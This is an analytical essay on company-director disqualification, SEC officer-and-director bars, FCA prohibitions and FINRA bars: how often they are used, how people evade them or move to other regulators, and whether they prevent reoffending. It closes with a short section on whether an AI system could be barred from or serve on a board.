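The scope of a bar usually fits the aim of incapacitation well. British disqualification bars people from managing a company indirectly as well as from holding the title of director, which makes sense only if the aim is to remove real control. Financial firms' duty not to employ prohibited people serves the same aim. Tariq Carrimjee's narrow order fitted it particularly closely. Farrell's bar fitted it less well, since it left him free to join any board outside finance.

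The length of a bar often does not match the aim of protecting the public. British judges set it mainly by how serious the past conduct was, and a director who gets a shorter bar by settling is not necessarily less dangerous. When the bar ends, he can return without proving that he has changed.

American officer-and-director bars are closer to incapacitation in principle, because *Patel* requires judges to predict future misconduct. In practice, though, the parties set the length by bargaining in most cases.

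British courts also consider deterrence when a disqualified person asks for permission to act as a director. In a 2012 case, the court had to balance protection of the public, deterrence and the applicant's legitimate needs, according to New Law Journal's *Companies* (2012). A court could therefore refuse an applicant who posed no danger, if letting him return so soon would do less to deter other directors.

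## How often are bars used, and against whom?

A bar can incapacitate only the people who receive one, and it will deter others only if they think they might be barred too. Both effects depend on how many people the authorities bar and whom they choose.

### The yearly counts

The SEC's fiscal year runs from October to September, and the British years in the table run from April to March.

| Bar | Year | Number | What the number counts |
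|---|---|---|---|
| SEC officer-and-director bar | 2000 | 38 | Bars requested |
| SEC officer-and-director bar | 2001 | 51 | Bars requested |
| SEC officer-and-director bar | 2002 | 126 | Bars requested |
| SEC officer-and-director bar | 2003 | 170 | Bars requested |
| SEC officer-and-director bar | Fiscal 2024 | 124 | People barred |
| SEC officer-and-director bar | Fiscal 2025 | 119 | People barred |
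| UK disqualification | 2023/24 | 1,222 | Orders and undertakings |
| UK disqualification | 2024/25 | 1,037 | Orders and undertakings |
| UK disqualification | 2025/26 | 1,158 | Orders and undertakings |
| UK disqualification | April and May 2026 | 182 | Orders and undertakings |
| FCA prohibition order | 2024/25 | 30 | Full and partial orders |
| FCA prohibition order | 2025/26 | 21 | Full and partial orders |
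| FINRA bar | Typical year until about 2015 | About 300 | Bars with a known date |
| FINRA bar | Yearly average since 2020 | About 150 | Bars with a known date |

In the SEC rows, the early figures count requests for bars and the later ones count outcomes, so the change from 170 to 119 does not show a fall in bars. A judge may refuse a request, the SEC may give it up in negotiations, or a court may order a bar in a case that began several years earlier. It is safer to compare the early figures with one another, and they show that requests more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2003. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which lowered the standard of unfitness, probably explains little of the jump in 2002, since it became law only at the end of July that year. The SEC was already reacting to Enron, and its enforcement director had been complaining since February about how courts treated bars.

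The SEC obtained 119 bars in fiscal 2025, according to its own results, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog published. Cooley's *SEC announces FY2025 enforcement results* (2026) gives 124 for the year before. Total enforcement actions fell much faster, from 583 to 456, the lowest number in at least 20 years according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen. The SEC therefore obtained about 26 bars for every 100 actions in 2025 (119 ÷ 456), up from 21 in 2024 (124 ÷ 583). The rate probably rose partly because the SEC's new leadership turned away from cases against firms for failing to keep business messages. Those cases brought large penalties but gave the SEC few individuals to bar.

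Actions fell again in fiscal 2026, to 348, of which 235 were "standalone", meaning new cases rather than follow-ups to another case or claims for late filings. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares the main results for the three years but leaves out bars. If the SEC obtained bars at the same rate per standalone action as in 2025, the 2026 total would be about 92 (119 ÷ 303 × 235). The true figure could well be higher, because courts were also finishing cases from busier years.

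The FCA prohibited fewer people in 2025/26 than in the year before, but it fined more people, 18, up from 13. Only 12 of its 21 prohibitions came from its enforcement investigators. The other nine came from a team that checks whether firms and individuals still meet the minimum standards. Prohibitions may rise again soon, because the FCA secured 17 criminal convictions, up from five, and it usually prohibits people after a conviction.

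### From counts to rates

The UK register has about 5.4 million companies, so the 1,158 disqualifications in 2025/26 amount to about one for every 4,700 companies. This ratio understates how common disqualification is among the directors who might face it, because many registered companies do no business, some people direct several, and the Insolvency Service mostly investigates companies that have failed.

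Insolvencies are a better denominator. About 25,000 companies a year become insolvent in Great Britain. In 2024/25, the agency obtained 955 disqualifications under section 6 against directors of insolvent companies, or 3.8 for every 100 insolvencies (955 ÷ 25,000). The agency reported signs of misconduct in 17% of insolvencies in 2023. At that rate, about 4,250 insolvencies a year would show such signs, and there would be 22 disqualifications for every 100 of them (955 ÷ 4,250). Some companies have two or three directors disqualified, so fewer than 22% of suspicious insolvencies lead to a disqualification.

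A disqualification risk of roughly one in five would worry a director who knew about it, but the risk applies only if the company fails, and disqualification usually comes about two years later. A director who misbehaves at a company that survives faces a much smaller risk. Of the 1,153 disqualifications the Insolvency Service (2026) first reported for 2025/26, only 109 fell outside section 6, and some of those followed criminal convictions.

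Many more people are under disqualification at any one time than are disqualified each year. Disqualifications averaged 1,139 a year over the last three years, and their mean length in 2025/26 was 8.1 years. If both figures stayed the same, about 9,200 people would be disqualified at once (1,139 × 8.1). The real number will be somewhat different because these counts leave out criminal cases in which the agency played no significant part.

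In finance, the American rate is much higher than the British one. Roughly a million people work in British financial services, and the FCA prohibited 21 of them in 2025/26, or about one in 48,000. FINRA oversaw 620,882 registered representatives in 2022, according to Tierney. At 150 bars a year, it would bar about one in 4,100 of them, more than ten times the British rate.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the British figure of a million includes cashiers and computer staff, while FINRA's figure covers only people registered to do securities business. But part of the gap is real, because FINRA relies on bars to make brokers answer its questions, whereas the FCA has other legal powers to compel answers.

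No comparable rate is available for officer-and-director bars. Dividing 119 by the number of people who run American public companies would be misleading, because many of the people barred by the SEC have never run one.

### Covid loans and small companies

Most British disqualifications now concern pandemic loans. Mather reports in *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us* that 737 cases in 2024/25 involved alleged abuse of Covid support schemes, as did 773 in 2025/26, or 74% of that year's 1,044 section 6 disqualifications. Another 119 involved unfair treatment of the tax authority, typically by paying other creditors while tax debts built up.

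Without the Covid cases, the totals would have been 391, 300 and 385 in the last three years, and the average length would have been much shorter. Covid cases averaged 9.4 years in 2025/26 and accounted for about 7,270 of the roughly 9,380 years of disqualification imposed (773 × 9.4, out of 1,158 × 8.1). The other 385 disqualifications averaged about five and a half years, close to the boundary between Dillon's minimum and middle brackets. The average Covid case falls well within the middle bracket, which is for serious cases.

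The share of Covid cases matters for any claim that the system is getting tougher or more active. Commercial lenders made most of these government-backed loans in 2020 and 2021, so the cases will eventually run out. Their number may already be falling. The Insolvency Service (2026) recorded 64 Covid cases among 92 section 6 disqualifications in April 2026, or 70%. Mather's totals for April and May together imply 40 out of 69 in May, or 58%. One month is weak evidence, and the agency often revises its figures, but total disqualifications will fall sharply in the next few years unless investigators find other cases to replace these.

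Most disqualified directors ran companies that closed through a creditors' voluntary liquidation, in which a company's directors and shareholders start winding it up because it cannot pay its debts. According to the Insolvency Service's *Section 6 director disqualifications by insolvency procedure by financial year* (2025), these liquidations accounted for 829 of 968 section 6 disqualifications in 2024/25, or 86%. Compulsory liquidations, which a court orders, accounted for 109, and administrations, in which a practitioner tries to rescue a company or sell its business, accounted for 17.

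Disqualifications are less frequent after administrations than after creditors' voluntary liquidations, but the gap in rates is much smaller than the gap in raw counts because administrations are much rarer. England and Wales had roughly 1,600 administrations and 19,000 creditors' voluntary liquidations in 2024. On those figures, there were about 1.1 disqualifications for every 100 administrations (17 ÷ 1,600) and 4.4 for every 100 voluntary liquidations (829 ÷ 19,000). Administration is more common among larger companies, so using the raw counts would overstate the evidence for the complaint that directors of large companies escape.

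Covid loans could explain much of what remains. Bounce Back Loans came with few checks, so they attracted the kind of fraud that a sole director of a tiny company could commit. This fraud is also simple to prove, because an investigator can compare the turnover on the loan form with the bank statements. Misleading accounts at a company with six directors take far longer to investigate. The Insolvency Service may therefore be choosing the cases it can win with less work, without meaning to favour anyone.

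The compensation figures also suggest that the companies involved are small. The agency obtained 125 compensation orders and undertakings in 2025/26, worth £4.55 million in total, an average of about £36,000. Settlements are evidently more common than the few reported decisions suggest.

Parliament extended section 6 to directors of dissolved companies, but few have been disqualified as a result. The agency disqualified 25 in 2022/23, 40 in 2023/24, 13 in 2024/25 and three in 2025/26. Dissolving a company is still a fairly safe way to avoid disqualification.

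### Why FINRA bars people

Tierney wanted to learn why brokers lose their careers. Even regulators had told him they were unsure. In the summer of 2023, he collected FINRA's public list of barred individuals, which had 8,833 entries going back to 1999. He wrote a program to download the records of the 5,308 entries that linked to BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers. He and his assistants collected another 656 descriptions by hand. He left out the other 2,869 entries, almost a third of the list, because they had only a name and a licence number.

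He then searched the descriptions for telling phrases and rule numbers. For example, a record containing "refused to produce" would count as a failure to provide information. This method takes little effort and is easy for others to repeat, but it misses misspellings and unusual wording.

Almost four-fifths of the bars involved an alleged failure to comply with a request for information, and in recent years the share was above 85%. Tierney gives lower figures, from over a third to more than half, for bars imposed in expedited proceedings. The two measures differ because a broker who refuses to answer can also face an ordinary disciplinary case. Most of the remaining bars were for serious dishonesty, such as fraud or taking clients' money. FINRA seldom barred anyone just for recommending unsuitable investments.

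The missing entries could change these shares, but probably not the main finding. About 4,770 of the 5,964 records he examined, or four-fifths, involved a request for information. The share of the full list would be 54% (4,770 ÷ 8,833) if none of the 2,869 missing cases involved one, and 86% if all of them did.

By contrast, an earlier study by the legal scholar Barbara Black, which Tierney cites, found that only five of 18 bars that had reached FINRA's highest appeal body were for failing to respond. This may be because people who ignore FINRA's letters also tend not to appeal. Published appeals make bars look more like a response to proven fraud than they usually are.

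Tierney's data on how the number of bars changed over time are less reliable than his data on the reasons for them. He found roughly 300 bars a year until about 2015 and an average of 150 since 2020, but he warns that missing dates make the count too low. FINRA reported barring more than 730 brokers in the two years before March 2020, or about 365 a year. The full list of 8,833 also averages about 360 a year over 24 and a half years. The number of bars may have fallen since 2020, but much of the apparent drop could come from gaps in the records. At 365 bars a year, FINRA would bar one in 1,700 registered representatives annually, compared with one in 4,100 at 150 a year.

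State regulators impose fewer bars. In 2021, they brought 1,284 administrative actions against licensed professionals and barred 61 people, which is just under 5% of the number of actions.

### Does the SEC spare senior people at large firms?

Jones argues that the SEC seldom tries to bar directors or senior executives of large firms. Much of her evidence comes from the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC announced that it had charged 66 senior executives over the crisis, but Jones found only one top executive of a large financial institution who had been barred for fraud that contributed to it. He was Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive of the mortgage lender Countrywide, who paid $67.5 million and accepted a permanent bar. Two of his colleagues accepted temporary bars. Citigroup's finance chief and head of investor relations were not barred. They paid $100,000 and $80,000 to settle claims that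 they had misled investors about the bank's exposure to risky mortgages.

*SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC brought 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2026, down from 56 the year before and the fewest since records began in fiscal 2010. A larger share of these actions named individuals than in any of the previous ten years, but the number that did was still small because there were so few actions overall.

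Many of the year's prominent defendants ran private investment schemes. *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026) describes cases against the founder of Goliath Ventures, which allegedly raised at least $425 million from over 1,300 investors, and the founder of AKL Transport, which allegedly raised at least $127 million. The SEC has good reason to pursue schemes this large, but their founders have little in common with the bank executives Jones had in mind.

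Senior people at large firms may commit less fraud, since large firms have auditors, lawyers and internal controls. There are also far more small firms than large ones, so even an impartial regulator would mostly bar people from small firms. Jones doesn't compare the number of bars with the amount of misconduct at each kind of firm, which nobody can measure directly. Her count of outside directors has the same weakness, because outside directors have fewer opportunities to commit fraud than the executives they supervise.

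Stavros Gadinis avoided part of this problem by studying only brokerages and staff the SEC had already accused. According to Tierney, he found that defendants from small firms were barred more often than those from large ones. Differences in how many people offend cannot explain this, but differences in what they did might. For example, an employee of a large bank may be accused of poor supervision, while the owner of a small brokerage is accused of theft. The data also come from before 2010, when Congress widened the SEC's power to impose industry bars.

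The number of SEC cases against large firms evidently depends a great deal on what the agency chooses to pursue. Actions against public companies fell by 71% in a single year, which a change in misconduct cannot explain. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that the agency no longer measures success by the number of cases, and it brought no foreign bribery cases against public companies in 2026, after the White House paused criminal enforcement of the foreign bribery law.

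A more convincing explanation is that fraud is harder to prove against people at large companies. To obtain an officer-and-director bar, the SEC must show that the person intended to deceive investors or was reckless about whether they would be deceived. In a small scheme, the founder often writes the false statements and spends the money himself. In a large bank, a misleading figure may pass through several departments before the chief executive signs the accounts, and each person can blame someone else. Many directors Jones would like to bar were inattentive, which is usually negligence rather than fraud.

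Jones replies that private investors brought claims against some of the same people. Judges allowed cases to proceed against Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers and Charles Prince of Citigroup, finding a strong inference that they had known about misleading statements or been reckless. This is a good argument that the SEC could have filed cases, but not that it would have won them, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Both lawsuits were settled before a court could test the evidence at trial, and insurers paid the full $90 million on behalf of Lehman's directors and officers.

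Settlement probably also explains why some executives were not barred. Michael Perry, the chief executive of the failed lender IndyMac, paid $80,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The SEC had originally intended to seek a bar, but he did not agree to one. An executive with good lawyers and a career to protect has good reason to fight a bar harder than a modest payment, and the SEC avoids years of litigation by dropping its demand for one. Doubts about its evidence may also have made the SEC more willing to settle, so it is hard to tell how much the lack of a bar reflects weak evidence and how much it reflects bargaining.

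James Kidney, a veteran SEC enforcement lawyer, gave a less flattering explanation in 2014. He said the agency "rarely goes to the penthouse floors" and that his superiors cared more about getting well-paid jobs after leaving the agency than about bringing difficult cases. His account deserves some weight because he saw these decisions being made, but he was criticising colleagues who had disagreed with him. The SEC could help outsiders judge between these explanations by publishing the size of each defendant's firm, whether it considered a bar, and why it dropped any bar it had considered.

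## Do bars prevent further misconduct?

A bar prevents harm only if the barred person stays out of the role, does not do the same damage elsewhere, and would have done more harm without the bar. Some offenders would have lost their jobs or stopped offending anyway. Researchers have studied several of these conditions, mostly in American finance, but usually one at a time and seldom among barred people.

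### Marlen Johnson signs his own name

In 1996, a federal court in Texas permanently barred Marlen Johnson from serving as an officer or director of any company that reports to the SEC. The agency had accused him of masterminding a scheme to manipulate share prices, and he had settled. On 19 October 2001, he became president, secretary and a director of a publicly traded shell company (one with little or no business of its own) that was eventually renamed R&RX Group. According to the SEC's *Jeffrey C. Hays, Marlen V. Johnson, and James M. Nilsson* (2002), Johnson signed the company's annual and quarterly reports and filed them with the agency without mentioning his bar.

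He used no alias or front person, so anyone at the SEC who compared his signature with the agency's list of past defendants would have found him. But the SEC's *Marlen V. Johnson* records that the agency did not go to court until 5 September 2002, more than ten months after he took the posts. Jeffrey Norris, who prosecuted the case, told the magazine CFO that a third party had supplied the information.

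Once the SEC acted, Johnson ignored an order to explain himself and missed the hearing, so the judge ordered his arrest and set a daily fine that began at $4,000 and doubled each day up to $128,000. After Johnson had gone to jail, the judge ruled that he owed $290,975, according to the SEC's *Jeffrey C. Hays, Marlen V. Johnson, and James M. Nilsson* (2003). This consisted of $120,000 in daily fines, a $120,000 penalty for the misleading reports and $50,975 for the SEC's lawyers. But CFO reported that the SEC later dropped its complaint about unpaid penalties without collecting them.

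The SEC also asked for an order cancelling the registration of R&RX's shares. That may have been the more useful step, because brokers generally cannot trade shares once the SEC has cancelled their registration. It also did not depend on the cooperation of Johnson, who had already ignored an order addressed to him personally.

### Who checks that barred people stay out?

In 2004, John Heine, an SEC spokesman, told CFO that to find barred people, reviewers compared the names of officers and directors with the agency's enforcement database whenever a company first sold shares to the public. They made only random spot-checks of later reports. The SEC kept no count of these checks or of the people they caught, and Norris had "no idea" how often people broke their bars. Heine thought companies should make sure they did not appoint a barred person.

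This works reasonably well for a large company that is hiring a stranger, since a background check will probably turn up the bar or something else suspicious. It does not work when the barred person runs the company, as Johnson did. John Peloso, a former SEC trial lawyer, thought there was no excuse for missing such cases, because public companies send their filings to the SEC and a computer could compare the names.

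The main change since then is a public search tool. The SEC's chairman had promised a database of people who had been barred or suspended, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Gotcha! SEC Searchable Database Flags Enforcement Records* (2018). The tool the SEC (2018) launched covers anyone with a judgment or order against them, whether or not it includes a bar. It is meant for investors checking the person selling them something. The results include only cases the SEC filed between October 1995 and January 2025. Johnson's original case is probably missing, since its number suggests that the SEC filed it early in 1995.

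The tool lets an investor or employer find a barred person in a minute, but only if they think to search. The SEC does not appear to have announced that it now compares every filing with its list of barred people. Without such a check, nobody can reliably estimate evasion, which is part of e in the earlier formula. The known cases are a poor basis for an estimate because they include only people who were caught, and Johnson made himself unusually easy to catch.

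Other people do more to hide their identities. A court had forbidden a man named Medoff to sell securities, either directly or through a company he controlled. He took over a financial firm anyway and collected about $1.8 million in fees while using an alias, according to InvestmentNews' *Court jails advisor for flouting SEC ban and running firm*. Because of the alias, comparing names would not have exposed him. He pleaded guilty to criminal contempt in 2024, and the judge noted a pattern of misconduct going back to the 1990s.

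### Identity checks at Companies House

Britain has made aliases harder to use. For most of its history, Companies House recorded directors' names without verifying them, so a disqualified person could register a new company under an invented name or with a different spelling and date of birth. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, new directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025. Existing directors had to do so when their company filed its next annual confirmation statement, over the following year. The people who ultimately control a company must also verify their identity.

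Most people verify their identity online by scanning a passport or driving licence and then their own face. An accountant, solicitor or company formation agent authorised by Companies House can do the check instead. Each person receives a code that links all their appointments. Companies House can also compare verified directors with its register of disqualified people.

This should stop a disqualified person from registering under an invented name and make it much harder to use a stranger's stolen identity. Authorised agents are probably the weak point, because a careless or corrupt one could approve a false identity.

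Identity checks do much less to stop front people. A cousin who lends his name to a family firm is a real person with a real passport, so he will pass. InvestmentNews' *Court upholds permanent bans for broker-dealer in SEC shell fraud case* describes an American case in which two men created a series of shell companies with "straw officers" who knew from the start that they would receive a cut when the shells were sold. An identity check would have confirmed that these officers existed, but it would not have revealed that they were fronts.

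The checks also do not affect a disqualified person who gives the orders without registering in any role. As aliases become harder to use, some people who would have used one will probably recruit a front person instead. That is still some improvement, because a front person can refuse, demand money or talk to investigators.

### Prosecutions and audits

The Insolvency Service prosecutes people who run companies while disqualified. The number of convictions is a poor measure of how well disqualification works, because it can rise either when more people break their bans or when investigators look harder.

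An audit can detect failures that never reach a court. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Insolvency and the Conduct of Directors* (2006) examined Northern Ireland's separate but similar system. Insolvency practitioners and the official receiver had six months to report on the directors of a failed company. In 774 cases from 1991 to 2002, about half of all those submitted, 40% of the final reports were late. When private practitioners suspected unfit conduct, they met the deadline 27% of the time, compared with 52% for the official receiver's staff.

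The auditors were more worried about quality. Inspectors visited practitioners regularly but did not check whether the practitioners' opinions about directors were sound. An internal review at the official receiver's office had found files with no sign of an investigation, and cases in which staff had wrongly cleared directors of unfit conduct. The government department responsible accepted the review's recommendations and said performance had since improved.

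A wrongly cleared director can start another company immediately, so these failures may matter more than evasion by people already disqualified. But the auditors looked at how well officials assessed conduct, handled cases and dealt with directors and practitioners. Officials could meet every deadline without preventing any harm, and the auditors did not set out to learn whether disqualified directors went on to harm more creditors.

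### Moving to another regulator

A person can obey a bar and still do similar harm in a job it does not cover. In March 2017, FINRA permanently barred Frank Black, a financial adviser in North Carolina, after concluding that he had produced false documents, given false testimony and traded excessively in clients' accounts. Black denied the allegations and appealed. He kept a state licence to sell insurance, and until 2020 his firm's website advertised his long career as a broker without mentioning the bar. His lawyer said in 2022 that Black was not selling insurance or supervising anyone.

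In *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022), Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson examined how many brokers follow this route. They downloaded the records of 1.2 million people registered with FINRA at some point between 2010 and 2020, and matched them by computer with the registers of investment advisers, commodity traders and insurance agents. When they checked 150 matches by hand, only 2% were wrong. If three academics could do this with millions of records, the SEC should be able to compare company filings with a few thousand barred names.

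Of the 395,887 people who left FINRA's register during the decade, 133,827 (34%) were still registered to work in another part of finance. People with bad records were more likely to stay in finance. Among leavers whose sex the researchers could identify, about 22,100 had committed serious misconduct, and about 8,900 of those (40%) stayed.

Former brokers with the worst records tended to move into insurance. Nearly 12% of those who sold insurance had serious misconduct on their records, compared with under 5% of FINRA brokers. The work can be very similar, because insurance agents sell annuities, contracts that pay an income and often depend on the stock market, but the supervision is weaker. Some states take action against one agent in 100 each year and others against one in 1,000, and customers have no national website where they can look up an agent's misconduct.

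The table gives the annual rate of new misconduct among people who already had a record. The wider measure also counts cases in which a customer received a settlement.

| Where the person worked | Serious misconduct | All misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Still registered with FINRA | 2.00% | 2.54% |
| Moved to investment advice | 2.32% | 2.33% |
| Moved to insurance | 2.64% | 2.83% |

Honigsberg and colleagues go further than their figures justify when they conclude that people with a record who leave FINRA are "much more likely to reoffend" than those who stay. The reoffending rate in insurance is 32% higher on the narrow measure but only 11% higher on the wide one, and on the wide measure people who moved to investment advice reoffended slightly less than those who stayed. Some of the difference may also arise because people with records who left tended to have more past incidents. On the other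 hand, more misconduct probably goes unrecorded in insurance because supervision there is weak.

Even if the true rates are equal, the result counts against bars, because it means that changing regulators does not make these people any safer. If the 40% who carry on elsewhere do as much harm as before, displacement alone puts e at about 0.4, so a bar loses two-fifths of its effect even if nobody breaks it.

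That estimate may be too low. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) reports that 79% of people leaving FINRA's register held an insurance licence when they left, whereas the 2022 figures imply only about 13% (50,777 ÷ 395,887). The earlier data included only licences still active in the summer of 2020, so it excluded people who had since given theirs up, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

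The 2025 paper also comes closest to an experiment. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules intended to push high-risk brokers out of the business, and thousands left as a result. Of these, 98% are now registered to sell insurance, and they either were already registered when they left or registered soon afterwards. The rules were not bars, but they removed risky people from one register, as a bar is supposed to do. An insurance licence does not prove that someone is doing harm.

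Most of the people in both papers left without a bar. A bar may affect someone's later career more than an ordinary departure does, since a state insurance regulator can take it into account. One adviser, Corbman, accepted a permanent FINRA bar and gave up his Virginia insurance licence after a state investigation. This closed off licensed jobs, but he could still seek money from investors without a licence. He went on to raise $4.27 million for an options-trading scheme without telling investors about the bar or the surrendered licence, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-Virginia rep barred, ordered to disgorge $4.15M over options scheme collapse*. Only $120,000 went back to investors.

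Jayne Barnard, who proposed the factors that courts use to judge unfitness, later studied con artists who sell worthless shares and supposedly risk-free investments. *Securities Fraud, Recidivism, and Deterrence* (Barnard, 2008) describes how they often move between states and schemes with little interruption from the authorities. Barnard suggests, as a hypothesis, that some may be "hard wired" to commit fraud. If she is right, threats will not deter them, and the authorities would have to rely on incapacitation. But a bar does little to incapacitate someone who sells fake investments by telephone, because he can do so without a regulator's permission.

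### How often do people offend again without a bar?

The value of a bar also depends on r, the rate at which the person would have offended if left in the job. The best evidence for r comes from people with misconduct on their records who were allowed to keep working. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the records of all 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of FINRA's 23 disclosure types as misconduct, because a complaint or an investigation does not prove that an adviser did anything wrong.

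About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, even compared with colleagues in the same firm, place and year, which rules out bad firms or more demanding customers as the whole explanation. A third of offenders had offended more than once, according to the version that Egan and colleagues published in 2019, though the working paper gives both a quarter and a third.

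Past misconduct is therefore a good reason to watch someone, and American judges are partly right to treat a clean record as evidence that a defendant will not reoffend. But a record is much less useful for predicting what any one person will do. At the 2.54% annual rate in the table, about 77% of advisers with a record would go ten years without another recorded incident (0.9746 to the power of 10). A regulator would have to bar about four of them for ten years to prevent one incident, even if nobody evaded the bar, moved to similar work or committed the misconduct in their place.

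Bars may still be worthwhile. Egan and colleagues found that the median settlement with a customer was $40,000 but the mean was $550,000, so a few cases cause most of the loss. At the mean, each ten-year bar would save customers about $140,000 (0.0254 × 10 × $550,000). At the median, it would save them about $10,000, far less than most advisers would lose by being barred. People who receive bars have usually done something worse than the average adviser with a record, so they may also be more dangerous, though no one has measured how much more.

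### What do employers do anyway?

Employers exclude some offenders without a court's help. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department held responsible for false financial reporting in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those were explicitly fired. They were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders a lot or if the company was well governed. Twenty-eight percent of the 2,206 faced criminal charges.

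If a company would have dismissed an executive anyway, a bar can protect only other companies that would have hired the executive. The 93% figure does not show whether any would have. It also includes people who left because of a bar, and it may be out of date. CPA Practice Advisor, reporting on a study of 237 cases from 2003 to 2015, says changes in enforcement priorities eased the consequences of false reporting during those years.

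Private lawsuits give a better idea of what happens without a bar, because shareholders who sue a company cannot ask for one. Correia and Klausner, in *Are Securities Class Actions “Supplemental” to SEC Enforcement?*, found that chief executives, finance chiefs and other officers were more likely to leave after such a suit. Those who left were less likely to find a comparable post at another public company. The effect on jobs was smaller than after an SEC case. Bars could explain some of that difference, but the SEC may also choose cases with stronger evidence, which employers would react to as well.

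Outside directors seem to escape consequences more easily. Jones points to former Enron directors and directors of financial firms that failed in 2008 who stayed on the boards of other public companies. She also cites a study of the financial crisis by Steven Davidoff and others, who concluded that the job market did not give outside directors enough reason to do their work properly. But Egan and colleagues mention earlier studies in which directors lost board seats after their companies corrected false accounts or committed fraud.

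These findings may be compatible. Other companies can avoid a director whose own board published false accounts, but in a general crisis so many boards fail together that it is harder to say who was to blame. Jones argues from the crisis evidence that the SEC should bar more outside directors, since the market will not exclude them. Her argument is sound for directors who were likely to fail again, but keeping other board seats does not show that a director did any harm in them.

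About half of financial advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs within a year, and 44% of those who do find another job in the industry within the next year. Roughly 72% of offenders therefore still work as advisers (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.44). A bar would change what happens to most of them, but it would change much less for executives in SEC cases.

The same reasoning suggests that bars add most at small companies whose directors own the shares. No board can dismiss such a director, and he can start again without having to win a new employer's trust. But these companies are also the easiest for a barred person to keep running through a relative. Large companies have the background checks that make a bar effective, but they are the least likely to hire the person even without one.

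While a barred person is in prison, the bar usually prevents little misconduct that prison doesn't already prevent. Karpoff and colleagues found that jail sentences averaged 4.3 years.

### What happens to the vacancy?

Removing an adviser does little to protect customers if the firm replaces him with someone just as likely to commit misconduct. Egan and colleagues found that some firms seem to specialise in misconduct. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with one in 36 at another. Firms with many offenders were more willing to hire advisers dismissed elsewhere for misconduct, and less likely to dismiss their own staff for it. These firms tended to serve ordinary savers, who may not know they can look up an adviser's record.

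The results can be used to estimate s, the share of the prevented harm that a replacement causes instead. Past offenders are five times as likely to offend as a typical colleague at the same firm, so replacing one with such a colleague should cut the rate of misconduct by about four-fifths, which makes s about 0.2. If the firm hires another offender, s is close to 1 and the bar prevents almost no harm overall. A firm that fills half its vacancies in each way would have an s of about 0.6.

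This assumes that the replacement takes over the same customers and that the five-fold difference comes from the people themselves. The second assumption is doubtful because two advisers in one office can have different managers or sales targets.

Advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct at firms whose executives or officers had records of misconduct. If such executives cause misconduct among their advisers, barring one executive could protect the customers of hundreds of advisers. But dishonest executives may also choose to join firms that already make money from misconduct, where a replacement would face the same temptation. A regulator that suspects this would do better to change how the firm pays its staff, or to close the firm, than to keep barring the people it employs.

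### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to compare the harm later done by barred people with that done by similar people who weren't barred, or to measure how many other people a bar deters. The research on advisers mostly covers people who weren't barred, and the research on executives doesn't separate the effects of bars from those of dismissal, prison and disgrace.

Comparing disqualified directors with other directors would be misleading, because the authorities choose the worst cases. Even if disqualified directors later did more harm than the others, the ban might have reduced that harm. Britain would be a good place for a fairer comparison. The Insolvency Service cannot pursue every suspicious case, so it could choose by lottery among borderline cases that it would be equally willing to pursue or drop. It would pursue the most dangerous directors as usual.

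Researchers could then follow both groups for ten years, counting later insolvencies, unpaid taxes, losses to creditors and convictions. They would have to include companies run by relatives or registered at the same address, to catch evasion, and businesses run without a company, to catch displacement. They should also check who took over any company that survived, and keep following both groups after the bans ended. A difference between the groups that lasted only as long as the bans would point to incapacitation, while one that persisted would suggest that the banned directors had learned something or feared a second ban.

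The study would not have to be very large. If directors reoffended at the 2.54% annual rate found among advisers, about 12% of the undisqualified group would do so within five years. If disqualification halved that, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Britain disqualifies about three times the number needed for one group every year. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more people. A lottery would also leave some suspected offenders free to run companies, but the agency already leaves most of them free and learns nothing by doing so.

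Whether bans deter other people needs a separate test, because both groups in the lottery would face the same threat of being banned. Few directors seem to know much about disqualification, so the British government could write to a random half of new directors, explaining what leads to a ban and how many people receive one. It could then compare how the two halves keep their accounts and pay their taxes. If the letters made no difference, bans might still deter people, since directors may ignore letters but notice when a competitor is disqualified. If the letters worked, the government could prevent misconduct for little more than the cost of postage.

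## What would it mean to bar an AI system from a role?

A regulator that wanted to bar an AI system would first have to decide what the bar applied to. A disqualified director is the same person whatever name he registers under, so checking his passport and face helps to enforce the ban. An AI system has no face to check, and its developer can copy it, alter it or replace it with a new version in a few months.

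### AI systems on company boards

Every British company must have at least one human director. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain that any legal person, including another company, can serve as an additional director. The law treats an AI system as neither a human nor a legal person, so it cannot be a director. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2020), the Act requires every director to be human, but the official notes contradict this. The difference matters a little because a company serving as a director could let an AI system make its decisions. But that company must also have a human director of its own, who would be responsible for those decisions.

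Australia, like Delaware, allows only human directors. The rules for officers can be looser. According to JD Supra, California's statute lists the officers a corporation must have without expressly requiring them to be human, although it refers to an officer as a "person".

Some companies have announced AI board members anyway. In 2014, a Hong Kong investment firm announced that a program called VITAL would be one. According to Moeslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, VITAL did not at first have an equal vote on all financial decisions and never became a director in law. The human directors treated it as an observer. *AI & Boards* (2024) reports that an Abu Dhabi company similarly made a system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer.

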